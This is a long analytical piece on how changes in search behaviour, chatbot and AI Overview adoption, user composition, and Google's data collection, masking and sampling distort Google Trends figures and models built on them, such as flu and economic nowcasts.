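Google's suggestions depend partly on a person's location and earlier searches, and Google removes predictions that break its policies. But because Google favors trending queries, its suggestions could enlarge a surge in searches that began with the news. For example, if news coverage alarms people and they search for flu, Google may start suggesting flu searches to others, some of whom will choose them.

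### Follow-up searches

People often search again when the first results don't help. *Orthogonal Query Expansion* (2011) examines a search log in which people gave up on 44,005 sequences of searches without clicking a result. After 30,842 of these (70%), they ran a related search, meaning one whose results overlapped with those of the first. Some people who clicked nothing may have found what they wanted on the results page, but many of the repeat searches probably reflect poor results.

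An improvement to the search engine can therefore look like a fall in interest. Suppose 10,000 people search for "flu" and 3,000 of them search again using another flu term. If better ranking halves the number who need to search again, the total falls from 13,000 to 11,500. A model that adds up all these searches would lower its estimate from 2.0% to 1.8%, even though just as many people are ill. Google Trends excludes repeated searches by the same person within a short time, but presumably still counts a follow-up in different words.

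Dividing by all searches gives some protection. If better ranking reduces searches on every topic by the same proportion, both the top and the bottom of the fraction shrink equally and the search share stays the same. If searches for a term fall by a fraction a, and all searches fall by a fraction b, then

new search share = old search share × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)

When a and b are equal, the two brackets cancel. When they differ, the share moves.

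| Fall in flu searches | Fall in all searches | Change in search share | Estimate (true level 2.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | None | 2.0% |
| 30% | 10% | 22% lower | 1.6% |
| None | 10% | 11% higher | 2.2% |

In the last row, people search for flu as often as before, but the estimate rises because they search less for other things.

Recent changes in search volume have been uneven. Fractl and Search Engine Land tracked more than a million common search terms from the markets of 379 brands. According to *29% of Search Volume Is Declining*, a summary by the marketing agency Anicca, about 40% of the terms lost a meaningful number of searches and about 20% gained, while the total hardly changed. Financial technology had the largest fall, at nearly 38%, followed closely by health and wellness. If flu terms lost a third of their searches while the total stayed level, a model based on them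 that gave 2.0% before would now give 1.3%.

Anicca attributes the losses to AI answers. The counts alone can't establish that, because interest in the topics may also have changed and some users may have moved to chatbots. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that people make fewer conventional searches after they start using ChatGPT. Search trends for terms that matter to brands may also differ from those for other terms.

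### What AI Overviews do to clicks

AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of some Google results pages, do more than better ranking does because people can often read the answer without leaving the results page. Their effect on clicks is well established.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, using software they had agreed to install that recorded the pages they visited. Pew repeated their 68,879 different Google searches in April, and 18% produced an AI summary. Pew's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of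 pages without one.

Google objected that Pew had used a flawed method and an unrepresentative set of searches, PPC Land reported. A summary that appeared in April may also not have been there in March. Searches that produce summaries differ from those that don't, so some of the gap might have existed anyway. In Pew's fuller analysis, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found that the differences remained after they accounted for the length and form of the search and each person's habits, but they make no claim about cause.

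Agarwal and Sen's experiment can support a causal claim because they chose at random who saw Google's AI Overviews. In January and February 2026, they had 1,065 people in the US install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space, while 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

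When Google had an overview to show, people clicked through to outside websites 0.61 times per search without it and 0.38 times with it, a fall of 38%. Agarwal and Sen later revised the figure to 39.8%. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) also found that overviews reduced visits to Wikipedia.

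Answer pages don't change search counts by themselves. Someone who searches for "flu symptoms" and reads the overview has made one search, just like someone who clicks the first result.

### What AI Overviews do to searches

The experiment is much less informative about the number of searches. Agarwal and Sen found no effect on how often people searched. Among those who took part for the full two weeks, people who saw overviews averaged 98 searches and those who did not averaged 93. The standard error of the difference was 8.57 searches, so the data are consistent with anything from 22 fewer searches without overviews to 12 more. A 10% change in either direction would matter for a flu model, and this experiment could easily have missed it.

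*Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in July 2025 that overviews were driving over 10% more queries of the types that show them. The experiment does not contradict this, because Google would show an overview for only about 42% of the participants' searches, and 10% more of those would raise the total by only about 4%.

Agarwal and Sen found a small difference in the direction Google describes, but it's weak support. In the 20 days before the experiment, the people whose overviews were later removed had already visited Google about 10% less than the others, so they may just have been people who searched less.

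Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) cite two randomized experiments in which search tools built on language models halved the time people spent on a task and reduced the number of queries they made. The results may differ because people completing a task stop once they have an answer, whereas people at home can use the time they save to look up something else. An AI search tool is also a bigger change than a summary above the usual results.

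In Pew's data, people who didn't click on a link or end the session either searched Google again or went to a website that wasn't on the results page. Together, these two outcomes followed about 65% of pages with a summary and about 69% of pages without one. This suggests that follow-up searches didn't change much, unless the two outcomes moved in opposite directions.

There is even less evidence about which words people choose. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 43% of searches by the group that saw overviews were of a kind that triggers one, compared with 41% in the group that did not see them. The researchers take this as a sign that removing overviews did not alter the types of queries people made. But the comparison is too coarse to detect someone switching from "flu" to "flu treatment". Two weeks is also a short time for people to change their habits, and hiding overviews from 374 people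 can't show how the feedback loop would respond if everyone's searches changed.

If overviews change the number of searches, the change probably differs by topic, because Google shows overviews much more often for some searches than for others. In Pew's data, they appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of searches of ten words or more. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between March and April 2026 and got an overview for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other searches. So "how long does flu last" is probably much more likely to bring up an overview than "flu", and a model that relies on questions would be more exposed to any such change than one that relies on single words.

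### Longer questions and conversations

AI Mode, Google's conversational search, could change how people word their searches more than any list of suggestions. According to Google's May 2026 report *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.*, the average AI Mode query is three times as long as a traditional search. The most common first words are "what", "how", "I", "is" and "can". More than one query in six uses something other than text, such as voice or an image.

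People may be taking their complicated questions to AI Mode and still typing short ones into the ordinary search box, so these figures don't show that AI Mode makes the same person write three times as much. To test whether it does, someone would have to compare how the same people ask the same questions in AI Mode and in ordinary search.

Still, longer wording is a problem for models that count particular queries. A parent who once typed "flu symptoms child" might now write "My daughter has had a fever and a cough since yesterday, should I keep her home?" That question is about the same illness but contains none of the three words. If a tenth of the people whose queries a model counts switched to describing the problem in their own words, and the total number of searches stayed the same, the model's estimate would fall from 2.0% to 1.8%.

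Follow-up questions are even harder to match because they often leave out the subject. After asking about flu, a person can write "how long does it last?" Google reports that follow-up queries in AI Mode have grown by more than 40% a month on average in the US, and that all AI Mode queries have more than doubled every quarter, or grown by about 26% a month or more. Follow-ups may therefore be a growing share of AI Mode queries, although the second figure is only a minimum and may cover more countries.

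Searches are hard to count in a conversation because a follow-up can be a new question, a more precise version of the old one or just an acknowledgment. Agarwal and Sen therefore counted each whole conversation as a single search for their third group, 295 people whom they sent to AI Mode for every search. Many people in this group dropped out or installed other extensions to get around AI Mode, so their behavior is weak evidence of how people act when they choose to use it.

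During 2026, Google made it easier to move from an ordinary search into a conversation. In May, Google announced in *A new era for AI Search* a search box that expands as people type and offers AI-written suggestions as well as autocomplete. People could also ask a follow-up question from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode. Kerns (2026) reported in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* that in August some overviews on desktop began to open at full length, with a box for follow-up questions already showing.

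In October Google tested buttons at the top of AI Overviews that offer to refine a search. Clicking one opens AI Mode instead of changing the query, according to *Google AI Overviews Query Refinement Bubbles* (Schwartz, 2026). The buttons therefore start a conversation, unlike the searches Google began suggesting in 2011, which led to another ordinary search. As of May 2026, Google's public Trends site did not include data from AI Mode.

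## How changes in who searches shift the figures

A search share can change even when everyone searches as before. Suppose group A makes 60% of all searches and uses a health term in 1.0% of them, while group B makes the other 40% and uses it in 0.4%. The search share is then 0.6 × 1.0% + 0.4 × 0.4%, or 0.76%. If group A's portion of all searches falls to 40%, the search share falls to 0.4 × 1.0% + 0.6 × 0.4%, or 0.64%. A flu model that put flu at 2.0% of doctor visits before the change would now put it at 1.7%.

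With two groups, the size of this composition effect is

change in search share = change in A's part of all searches × (A's rate − B's rate)

which here is −0.20 × 0.6 percentage points, or −0.12 points.

A's searches can fall to 40% of the total either because B's more than double or because A's drop by more than half. The search share is the same in both cases.

| What happens | A's searches | B's searches | Searches for the term | Search share |
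|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600,000 | 400,000 | 7,600 | 0.76% |
| More people in B go online | 600,000 | 900,000 | 9,600 | 0.64% |
| People in A search less | 267,000 | 400,000 | 4,270 | 0.64% |

When group B grows, searches for the term rise by 26%, but its share of all searches falls by 16%. Something like this probably happened as the web spread in the 2000s. People leaving search engines for chatbots could cause a similar fall in share.

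### The long decline of "science"

Google Trends data begin in 2004, and the US search share for "science" gradually fell in the following years. *Tracking Activity in Real Time with Google Trends* (Woloszko, 2020), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), repeats Stephens-Davidowitz and Varian's explanation that Google's users were at first close to an expert community and the general population joined later.

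Other writers have guessed at the same cause for other subjects. Nextgov's *The Internet Is Losing Interest in Computers* (2014) suggests that computer enthusiasts made up a larger share of Google's users in 2004 than they did later. Slate Star Codex's *Working With Google Trends* (2018) considers whether newcomers diluted the students and early adopters who used to look up psychiatric terms.

A change in who searches can lower a term's search share only so far, because the share is an average of the groups' rates and cannot fall below the rate of the group that searches for the term least. If a term lost 80% of its search share through composition alone, some early users must have searched for it at least five times as often as some later ones. That is plausible for "science", but less so for a subject with broad appeal. Searches for games also fell, but Nextgov attributes this to people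 finding games in app stores while playing as much as ever. That would mean the search rates themselves had changed.

Conservation researchers have argued over the same problem. Several analyses took falling search shares as a sign that the public was losing interest in the environment. *Is interest toward the environment really declining?* (Ficetola, 2013) questioned this and recommended comparing environmental terms with unrelated ones. Zuzana Burivalova objected that earlier studies had used unadjusted Google Trends data, according to Mongabay's *Google searches reveal public interest in conservation is rising* (2018). Converting shares back into numbers of searches wouldn't solve the problem, though. In the example above, the number of searches for the term rises by a quarter when B grows, although nobody has become more interested in it.

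### The OECD's correction

The OECD Weekly Tracker estimates economic growth in 46 countries from Google Trends. It uses 215 of Google's search categories, such as "Autos and Vehicles", and 33 topics, which are groups of keywords that share a meaning across languages. Most of the categories lost search share over time, and Woloszko needed to remove this kind of drift for the tracker.

The correction starts from the formula for the search index. Taking logs turns its division into a subtraction:

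log(index) = log(searches in the category) − log(all searches) + constant

The constant comes from rescaling the peak to 100, and it differs from one category to the next. So does the number of searches in the category. The total number of searches is the same for every category in a country, so if it grows, it pulls all of the logged series down by the same amount. Woloszko estimates this common pull and removes it:

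1. Take the log of every series.
2. Smooth each one with a Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard tool in economics that separates a slow trend from shorter ups and downs.
3. Extract the first principal component of the trends, which is the single series that accounts for as much of their joint movement as possible. A principal component has no natural scale, so rescale it to have the same mean and standard deviation as the average of the logged series.
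4. Subtract the result from each of the logged series.

Woloszko then compares each category with the same month a year earlier, to remove the seasons. The topics stay in logs without that comparison.

The method assumes that any long-run trend the series share comes from the total number of searches. Woloszko defends this by noting that the categories range from "animal products" to "rail transport" and have little else in common. A recession can affect many of them at once, but smoothing keeps most of a short recession's effect out of the trend, so the correction doesn't remove that part from the series.

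As an alternative, Woloszko fitted one curved time trend to all the series together and got broadly similar results. This is reassuring about the statistical method, but it doesn't test the assumption that every shared trend is an effect of total search volume, because both approaches make that assumption.

### Where the correction fails

The assumption fails if real behaviour follows the same slow trend. If incomes stagnated and people searched 2% less each year for cars, holidays, furniture and other purchases, these searches would be down by 18% after ten years. If nearly all the series shared that decline, the correction would attribute it to growth in the total number of searches and add it back, so the corrected data would not show the slump.

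It also fails if a change in users affects some topics more than others. In the next table, early users' share of all searches falls from 80% to 20%, and neither group changes its habits. Because the table compares only a start and an end, the rescaled component is the average of the logged changes.

| Topic | Early users' rate | Newcomers' rate | Search share, start | Search share, end | Change | Change after correction |
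|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.82% | 0.28% | −66% | −42% |
| Software | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.88% | 0.52% | −41% | +1% |
| Jobs | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0% | +70% |

The correction works well for software, which is near the average, but it leaves much of the decline in science. It distorts the jobs series most, although that was the only one that was accurate before the correction. Both groups search for jobs equally often, so the raw share was stable, and the correction turns it into a 70% rise.

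Comparing each month's figure with the figure a year earlier reduces the error. A false rise of 70% spread evenly over ten years is about 5.5% a year. Woloszko doesn't make this comparison for the topics, which include "unemployment benefits" and "economic crisis", so their error isn't reduced in this way.

A trend can't be common to every kind of search. If each search belonged to exactly one topic, the topics' shares would add up to 100% every month, so some would have to rise when others fell. The correction therefore measures each series against the average of the 248 that Woloszko chose, and a different selection would give a different trend. The average of hundreds of varied series is probably steadier than the average in this three-topic example, but the errors for individual topics remain.

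A more direct correction would estimate each group's share of all searches and its search rate. Public data don't allow this, because nobody outside Google knows the demographic make-up of the people searching for a given health term (Portela, Freitas and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of Demographic and Clinical Subgroups in Google Trends Data*).

### Who searches and who doesn't

Surveys give a rough idea of who is missing from search data. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* cites official US figures showing that 58.5% of people had looked for health information online in the previous 12 months, so about four in ten added nothing to the count of health searches. People with less access to a primary care doctor rely on search engines more than others do. This affects flu models because people who search instead of seeing a doctor raise the search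 share without adding to doctor visits.

Coverage also varies by country. Moon and Barlev (2026), in *Google search data for psychological scientists*, put Google's share of internet searches worldwide at over 90%. Alibudbud (2023), in *Google Trends for health research*, cites 84% for December 2022, with 9% for Bing and less than 1% for the Chinese search engine Baidu. The Baidu figure looks far too low given China's population, so these worldwide totals probably miss much of the searching there. Google offers few services in China. Woloszko left China and Saudi Arabia out of the tracker because searches there seemed to relate differently to the economy. Alibudbud also warns that the data are less valid where few people are online or where speech isn't free.

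People can also switch search engines. Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* describes an experiment in which Wang, Gleason and colleagues recruited 1,100 US Chrome users and sent all of one group's Google searches to AI Mode for a week. The proportion of people using Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo rose by 11.2 percentage points. Google Trends would not record searches made on those engines.

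There is little direct evidence on age and education. Portela and colleagues suggest that younger, more educated and more technically skilled people are overrepresented in the data, but they could not measure this. Instead, they tested whether searches track hospital admissions better for some groups of patients than for others. They used past admissions and searches about the common cold to forecast a year of weekly asthma admissions in Portugal, Spain and Brazil, then compared the forecasts with actual admissions in each group.

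| Correlation between forecast and actual admissions | Portugal | Spain | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.75 | 0.83 | – |
| Men | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Aged 18 to 64 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| White patients | – | – | 0.92 |
| Black or Brown patients | – | – | 0.87 |

The forecasts worked better for old patients than for young ones, the opposite of what should happen if young people dominated the searches. But when the team compared searches directly with admissions, without a forecasting model, the correlation was stronger for younger patients in Portugal and Spain. The results for age therefore conflict, while both tests gave stronger results for women than for men. This doesn't prove that women do more of the searching, because the forecasts also used past admissions, and some groups' admissions may be easier to predict.

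### Do people who use chatbots search less?

Chatbots may now be changing who uses a search engine and for what. Search Engine Journal cites a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 42% used a chatbot to find information. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 AP-NORC poll in which 60% used AI for this at least some of the time. The AP-NORC figure is higher even though the poll is older, perhaps because "AI" covers more than chatbots. OpenAI said in November 2026 that searches on ChatGPT had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests for which ChatGPT looks something up on the web.

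Researchers disagree about whether these people search less than before. The table compares the main US studies.

| Study | People followed | Period | Length of follow-up | Change in ordinary searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla and colleagues | 2,041 new chatbot users | 2022–23 | More than 20 weeks | None for about 20 weeks, then down 21.7% |
| Gholami and colleagues | 4,394 new chatbot users | 2023–24 | 12 weeks | A brief rise, then unclear |
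| Shi and colleagues | 1,008 households new to ChatGPT | 2024–25 | 30 weeks | Up 25% in the first month, down 39% after 20 weeks |

UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes the study by Padilla, Lam and colleagues, who think the delay occurred because people kept checking a chatbot's answers with a web search until they learned which questions it handled well.

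In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found that people searched more, not less, in weeks when they used chatbots more. They also recorded the browsing of 308 Chrome users in 2025. Only about 8% of chatbot users' browsing sessions included a chatbot, and sessions with a chatbot but no search engine were rare. Similarweb data reported by Search Engine Journal show that 95% of ChatGPT users also visited Google in September 2025, and the same share did in May 2026. But one visit to Google in the period is enough to count, so someone could move most of their questions to ChatGPT and still be among the 95%.

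These findings conflict less than they seem to. Gholami and colleagues stopped following people after 12 weeks, about two months before Padilla and colleagues saw any decline. Shi and colleagues found first a rise and later a fall in the same households. The early rise could occur because conversations with ChatGPT prompt people to look things up, or because people take up a chatbot when they have more to find out, for example at the start of a job search. In the second case, some of the later fall would have happened anyway as the need passed.

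Shi and colleagues studied a change that users didn't choose. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. The team compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account to 429 that used Google's chatbot, Gemini. ChatGPT use rose, but the estimated change in ordinary searches was zero, with a margin of error of nearly four searches a week in either direction. The typical household made 18.5 searches a week, so the true change could still be substantial.

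Among households that had previously searched less than this, ordinary searches fell by 3.7 a week, or 36%. Extra ChatGPT use alone is hard to accept as the explanation, because these households added only about 0.11 sessions a week, and each would have had to replace about 34 searches. Existing ChatGPT conversations may have begun to replace searches once ChatGPT could look things up, and people may also have used ChatGPT on their phones, which the data don't cover. The drop could also be partly due to chance.

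The evidence for a lasting decline in searching among regular chatbot users is fairly good, since two teams found one in data from different years. But neither team can rule out that these people would have searched less anyway. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, which avoids that problem, search sessions fell by 0.92 a day from an average of 4.0. However, the experiment lasted only a week and forced people to use AI Mode for everything, which few would have chosen to do.

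### Which questions people take to chatbots

Padilla and colleagues found that searches containing words such as "how", "what" and "why" fell sharply, while searches for the name of a website held steady. People seem to have kept using the search engine to find particular websites but started asking their questions elsewhere.

Shi and colleagues couldn't see what people typed, so they looked at where searches led. After the February expansion, visits from search engines to online tools fell by an estimated 46% and visits to brands' own shopping sites by 27%, while visits to social media did not change detectably. A chatbot can do a calculation or describe a product, but it can't replace a discussion on Reddit. The two declines are uncertain, and the team could not distinguish them from zero with another statistical method.

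Much of what people do with chatbots never involved a search engine. Gholami and colleagues classified about a third of conversations as creative or generative, such as drafting a text. When people sought information, they asked for explanations in 60% of conversations and for simple facts in only about 4%. Many factual searches could still have moved to chatbots, because even a small share of all chatbot conversations could be large compared with the number of searches for one illness.

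None of these studies measures health searches separately. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* cites an estimate that 5% of chatbot prompts concern health and advice. Search engines have also begun to answer health questions with AI. *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic* cites figures showing that AI answered 1% of searches about COVID-19 in 2024 and more than 66% in 2025. Someone with a health question may now have less reason to leave Google for a chatbot than in 2023, when Padilla and colleagues' data end.

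Little is known about who uses chatbots, either. In Gholami and colleagues' sample, chatbot users were somewhat younger than the rest and slightly more likely to be students or unemployed. The differences were small, and the team had recruited mainly through Facebook advertisements. If the differences hold more widely, they matter for unemployment models too, because unemployed people, whose searches these models most depend on, would be among the first to ask chatbots instead.

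### What selective departure does to an older model

A model fitted before chatbots gives inaccurate estimates when some people, or some questions, leave search engines faster than others. The next table uses groups A and B again and applies Shi and colleagues' 39% decline in different ways. The true level is 2.0% of doctor visits throughout.

| What changes | Search share | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
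| Nothing | 0.76% | 2.0% |
| Both groups make 39% fewer searches of every kind | 0.76% | 2.0% |
| Only A makes 39% fewer searches of every kind | 0.69% | 1.8% |
| Only B makes 39% fewer searches of every kind | 0.83% | 2.2% |
| A makes 39% fewer searches for the health term and as many as before for everything else | 0.53% | 1.4% |

The estimate can be too high or too low, depending on whether the people who leave Google used to search for the term more or less than average. The error is largest when people take only their health questions to a chatbot and keep using Google for everything else. Padilla and colleagues' results look most like this case, because questions fell and searches for websites didn't.

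The real changes so far are probably smaller, because not everyone uses chatbots. In Shi and colleagues' data, ChatGPT reached at most about 8% of active households in any month. If all of those households had cut their searches by 39%, total searches would have fallen by about 3%. The same cut among the 42% of adults in Pew's 2026 survey would lower the total by about 16%, though many of them probably use chatbots only now and then. People also take up chatbots at different times and change their habits months later, so the model's error would build up gradually, with no clear date of failure.

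Departures also change how strongly the search data reflect illness in each group. Suppose departures have cut A's part of all searches from 60% to 40%, as in the first example, and a researcher has adjusted the model to give correct estimates for an ordinary week again. A flu wave that raises A's searches for the health term by half would have raised the search share by 39% before the change, but now raises it by 31%. The same wave in B would have raised the search share by 11% before the change, and now raises it by 19%. The adjusted model would therefore underestimate an outbreak in A and overestimate one in B.

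## How changes in data collection and publication shift the figures

Google can also shift the published figures by changing how it compiles them, even if people's searches stay the same. When someone in Ohio searches for "flu symptoms", Google works out where the person is, decides whether the search counts, and may include it in the sample behind Google Trends. It then calculates a search share and converts it to an index. Google doesn't publish the exact order of these steps, so the table shows a likely order.

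| Step | What Google does | What a change does to the series |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Assigns each search to a country, region and city | Moves searches from one place to another |
| Filtering | Drops quick repeats by the same person, queries with apostrophes or other special characters, and searches made by Google's own products | Changes the count for the term, the count of all searches, or both |
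| Sampling | Draws a random sample of searches | Makes the figures more or less noisy, and shifts them if the new sample covers different kinds of search |
| Masking | Publishes 0 when too few people searched, and adds random noise | Creates or removes zeros and false spikes, mostly for rare terms and small places |
| Rescaling and rounding | Sets the peak to 100 and rounds to whole numbers | Changes every value when the peak changes, and blurs the small ones |

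Location errors matter most for small places. Silk (2025), in *Bondi attacker search data is static, not a conspiracy*, reports biostatistician Jacques Raubenheimer's warning that internet traffic often passes through other cities or countries, so Google can assign a search to the wrong place. Suppose regions A and B each make a million searches, with flu terms in 0.10% of A's and 0.05% of B's, and Google wrongly assigns 200,000 of A's searches to B. B's published share is then 0.058%, and it falls to 0.050% when Google corrects the mistake. As a result, a model's estimate of flu's share of doctor visits in B falls from 2.0% to 1.7%. The search share for the two regions together stays the same.

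Rounding distorts the index most when interest in one week is far higher than in the others, as Moon and Barlev (2026) point out. If a pandemic week has an index of 100 and 50 times the usual interest, an ordinary week gets an index of 2. A 20% rise from that level, to 2.4, still appears as 2, but a 30% rise, to 2.6, appears as 3.

The effect of a change also depends on how far back Google applies it. If a new method covers only data from a certain date, every later download has a step at that date. If Google recompiles the whole history, the series has no step but no longer matches a copy saved earlier. A model fitted to the saved copy can then give wrong results on new data, even though each download looks smooth by itself.

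### The changes of 2011, 2016 and 2022

Google marks some changes with notes on its charts. Djorno and colleagues list three: better geographical assignment from January 2011, and improvements to data collection from January 2016 and January 2022. Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, reproduce a worldwide chart with notes for 2016 and 2022 but not 2011, presumably because a worldwide total doesn't depend on which country a search came from. In the notes they quote, Google mentions only "an improvement to our data collection system", without saying whether it raised or lowered the figures. Woloszko's OECD tracker corrects for the 2011 and 2016 changes.

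The 2022 change is the best documented because Myburgh (2022), in *Infodemiologists Beware*, happened to have downloaded data for another project in June 2022, weeks before Google changed its method, and could repeat the download afterwards. The data came from Google Health Trends, which researchers must apply to use. It gives the probability that a short search session includes a topic, without rescaling the peak to 100.

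Google told the service's users by email that it would use "a more comprehensive sample of search requests". It made the change on July 18, 2022, and applied it to all data from January 1. The date on a note can therefore be months earlier than the day the figures changed.

Myburgh compared June and July downloads of weekly figures for 421 topics in 30 countries and territories, or 12,630 series, covering January 2019 to May 2022. The median rank correlation between the two downloads was about 0.96 for each year from 2019 to 2021. For the 2022 weeks it was 0.262, and correlations for the middle half of the series ranged from 0.04 to 0.53.

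A rank correlation depends only on the order of the weeks by value. If Google had raised every 2022 value by the same percentage, the order would have stayed the same and the correlation would have remained high. The change must therefore have altered which weeks looked high and which looked low, so multiplying the new figures by a constant cannot undo it.

Part of the drop may come from the shorter period, because the 2022 data cover only 21 weeks and correlations tend to be lower when a series doesn't include a full seasonal rise and fall. Myburgh's count of unusually large differences between the two downloads is a better guide here. About half of all the 2022 values had changed abnormally, compared with less than 2% in each earlier year. Around 76% of the abnormal changes in 2022 were increases, and most topics seemed to rise over the first months of the year. Anyone who didn't know about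 the new method could mistake that rise for growing public interest.

A larger random sample should make figures steadier without raising them on average. The increase suggests that the new sample included searches that the old one missed, or that fewer values fell below Google's privacy threshold. Myburgh had only one download from before the change, so some of the differences for individual topics may also be due to chance.

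All of this evidence comes from Google Health Trends. The public Google Trends site has a note with the same starting date, and the same change may explain both, but Myburgh did not compare old and new figures from the public site. Djorno and colleagues cite Myburgh's result in their warning about public Google Trends data, which applies it more broadly than the evidence supports.

### The rise in zeros in 2024

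A zero in Google Trends means the number of searches fell below a threshold that Google does not disclose. Djorno and colleagues downloaded figures for the same 161 flu-related terms in 52 places several times in early 2024. Zeros made up 64% of the values on February 11, 84% two weeks later, and 87% by April 21. For "nasal congestion" in Alaska, the proportion of zeros rose by 104% between February and April.

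The team reports an overall rise of 40%, but the percentages they list give an increase of 31% by late February and 36% by late April. The proportion of values that a model could use changed more sharply, falling from 36% to 13%.

Djorno and colleagues write that the rise "may be linked to another algorithm update", because the number of zeros then stayed high. They cite no announcement from Google, but their inference is a good one if each download covered nearly the same years, as seems likely. Two more weeks of data can add very few zeros to a long series, so most of the new zeros must have replaced figures that Google had published earlier in the month, even though the number of searches people made in past years could not have changed.

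It is harder to tell what Google changed. A higher privacy threshold would produce more zeros, but so would a smaller sample, because it would contain fewer searches for each term.

The flu regression can't use weeks with a value of zero, because the logit of zero is minus infinity. Dropping those weeks would leave mainly the weeks with heavy searching, and replacing the zeros with a small number would make the estimate depend on which number the researcher picked. Djorno and colleagues reduce the problem by grouping related terms.

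### Sampling error

The figures also vary by chance, because Google calculates them from a sample. Cebrián and Domenech, in *Simulating the inconsistencies of Google Trends data*, treat each sampled search as an independent draw. If the sample contains n searches and the true search share is p, the number of searches for the term follows a binomial distribution with a mean of n × p. For a rare term, the typical size of the chance error, as a fraction of the true share, is then

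relative standard error ≈ 1 ÷ √(n × p)

Only the expected number of sampled searches for the term matters. The next table applies the formula to the flu model, with a true search share of 0.07% and a true level of 2.0% of doctor visits. The last column shows the estimates one standard error below and above the truth. About a third of downloads would give a figure outside that range.

| Searches in the sample | Expected flu searches | Relative standard error | Model's estimate |
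|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 38% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| 100,000 | 70 | 12% | 1.8% to 2.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 700 | 4% | 1.9% to 2.1% |

Google would have to sample four times as many searches to halve the sampling error. A US state has far fewer searches than the whole country, and a day has far fewer than a month, so a term with steady national or monthly figures can be too noisy to use at the state or daily level.

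Rescaling divides each week's value in the sample by the highest one, so chance error in that week affects all the others. The highest value often belongs to a week when searches were frequent and the sample happened to overstate them. If sampling error raised the peak by 10%, every other week's index value would be about 9% too low. Cebrián and Domenech give a small example in which the full set of searches would produce index values of 67, 100 and 67 for three periods, but the sample produces 0, 100 and 33.

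### What repeated downloads show

Researchers can measure this variation by repeating a request on several days. Moon and Barlev did so on six days, for the United States and each state, using the phrase "I'm sad" and the broader topic of sadness. Series without zeros had an average reliability of 0.95, where 1 means every download agrees. The average fell to 0.73 for series with up to 10% zeros and to 0.06 for those with more than half zeros, which is too low for analysis.

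In Moon and Barlev's simulation, a week with search volume near the privacy threshold can be zero in one download and have a high value in the next. Rovetta (2021), in *Reliability of Google Trends*, found something similar when comparing Italian cities by their searches about COVID-19. Perugia was missing from seven of 13 daily downloads and scored 98 or 100, at or near the top of the list, in the other six.

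Moon and Barlev's advice to treat zeros as missing data fits the evidence better than treating them as a sign of low popularity, because the same weeks are not zero every time. Cebrián and Domenech (2022), in *Is Google Trends a quality data source?*, were not very worried about zeros because they took a zero to correctly indicate that a term is unpopular.

Data for more popular terms also vary between downloads. Cebrián and Domenech downloaded data for the same four searches for Austrian cities, limited to travel, on six days in early 2021. The later downloads had correlations of 0.79 to 0.94 with the first. The researchers then used each download in the same model of tourist arrivals. The highest and lowest one-month forecasts differed by less than 1% of average monthly arrivals for Vienna and by 5% for Graz.

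A small amount of noise can also change a result when the real differences are small. Rovetta correlated searches about COVID-19 with the number of cases across Italy's regions. For the first wave in spring 2020, the rank correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.29, depending on which day in December the data was collected. The regions' index values were close together, mostly around 90, so a change of a few points was enough to reorder them.

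Google has attributed large differences between downloads of Google Trends data to rare terms. In *Experimental Evaluation of Scale, and Patterns of Systematic Inconsistencies in Google Trends*, Behnen, Kessler and colleagues tested this explanation with three German words: "sofa", "dachdecker" (roofer) and "kurzarbeit" (short-time work, a scheme in which the state tops up reduced wages). Germany's council of economic experts had used searches for "kurzarbeit" to estimate how many people were in the scheme. In daily data, the values for "kurzarbeit" varied by an average of 34% between downloads.

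In Behnen and colleagues' test, up to 35% of pairs of downloads differed significantly for some combinations of word and period, and they conclude that the samples are often unrepresentative. However, the test compares the general level of two series, and Google scales each download to its own peak. Two representative samples could therefore differ significantly because one had an unusually high peak by chance.

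They also argue that search volume explains too little, partly because "sofa" was not much steadier than "dachdecker" despite being far more popular. The sampling formula predicts the gap they found. "Sofa" gets about five times as many searches, so its error should be smaller by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. In daily data, "sofa" varied by 5.8% and "dachdecker" by 12.8%, or 2.2 times as much.

If chance alone caused the variation, a rough estimate from the same figures is that Google sampled about one in twenty German searches, or perhaps one in ten after allowing for error in the peak. Silk reports a sample of about 10%. Hölzl and colleagues emailed Google to ask about the sampling but got no reply.

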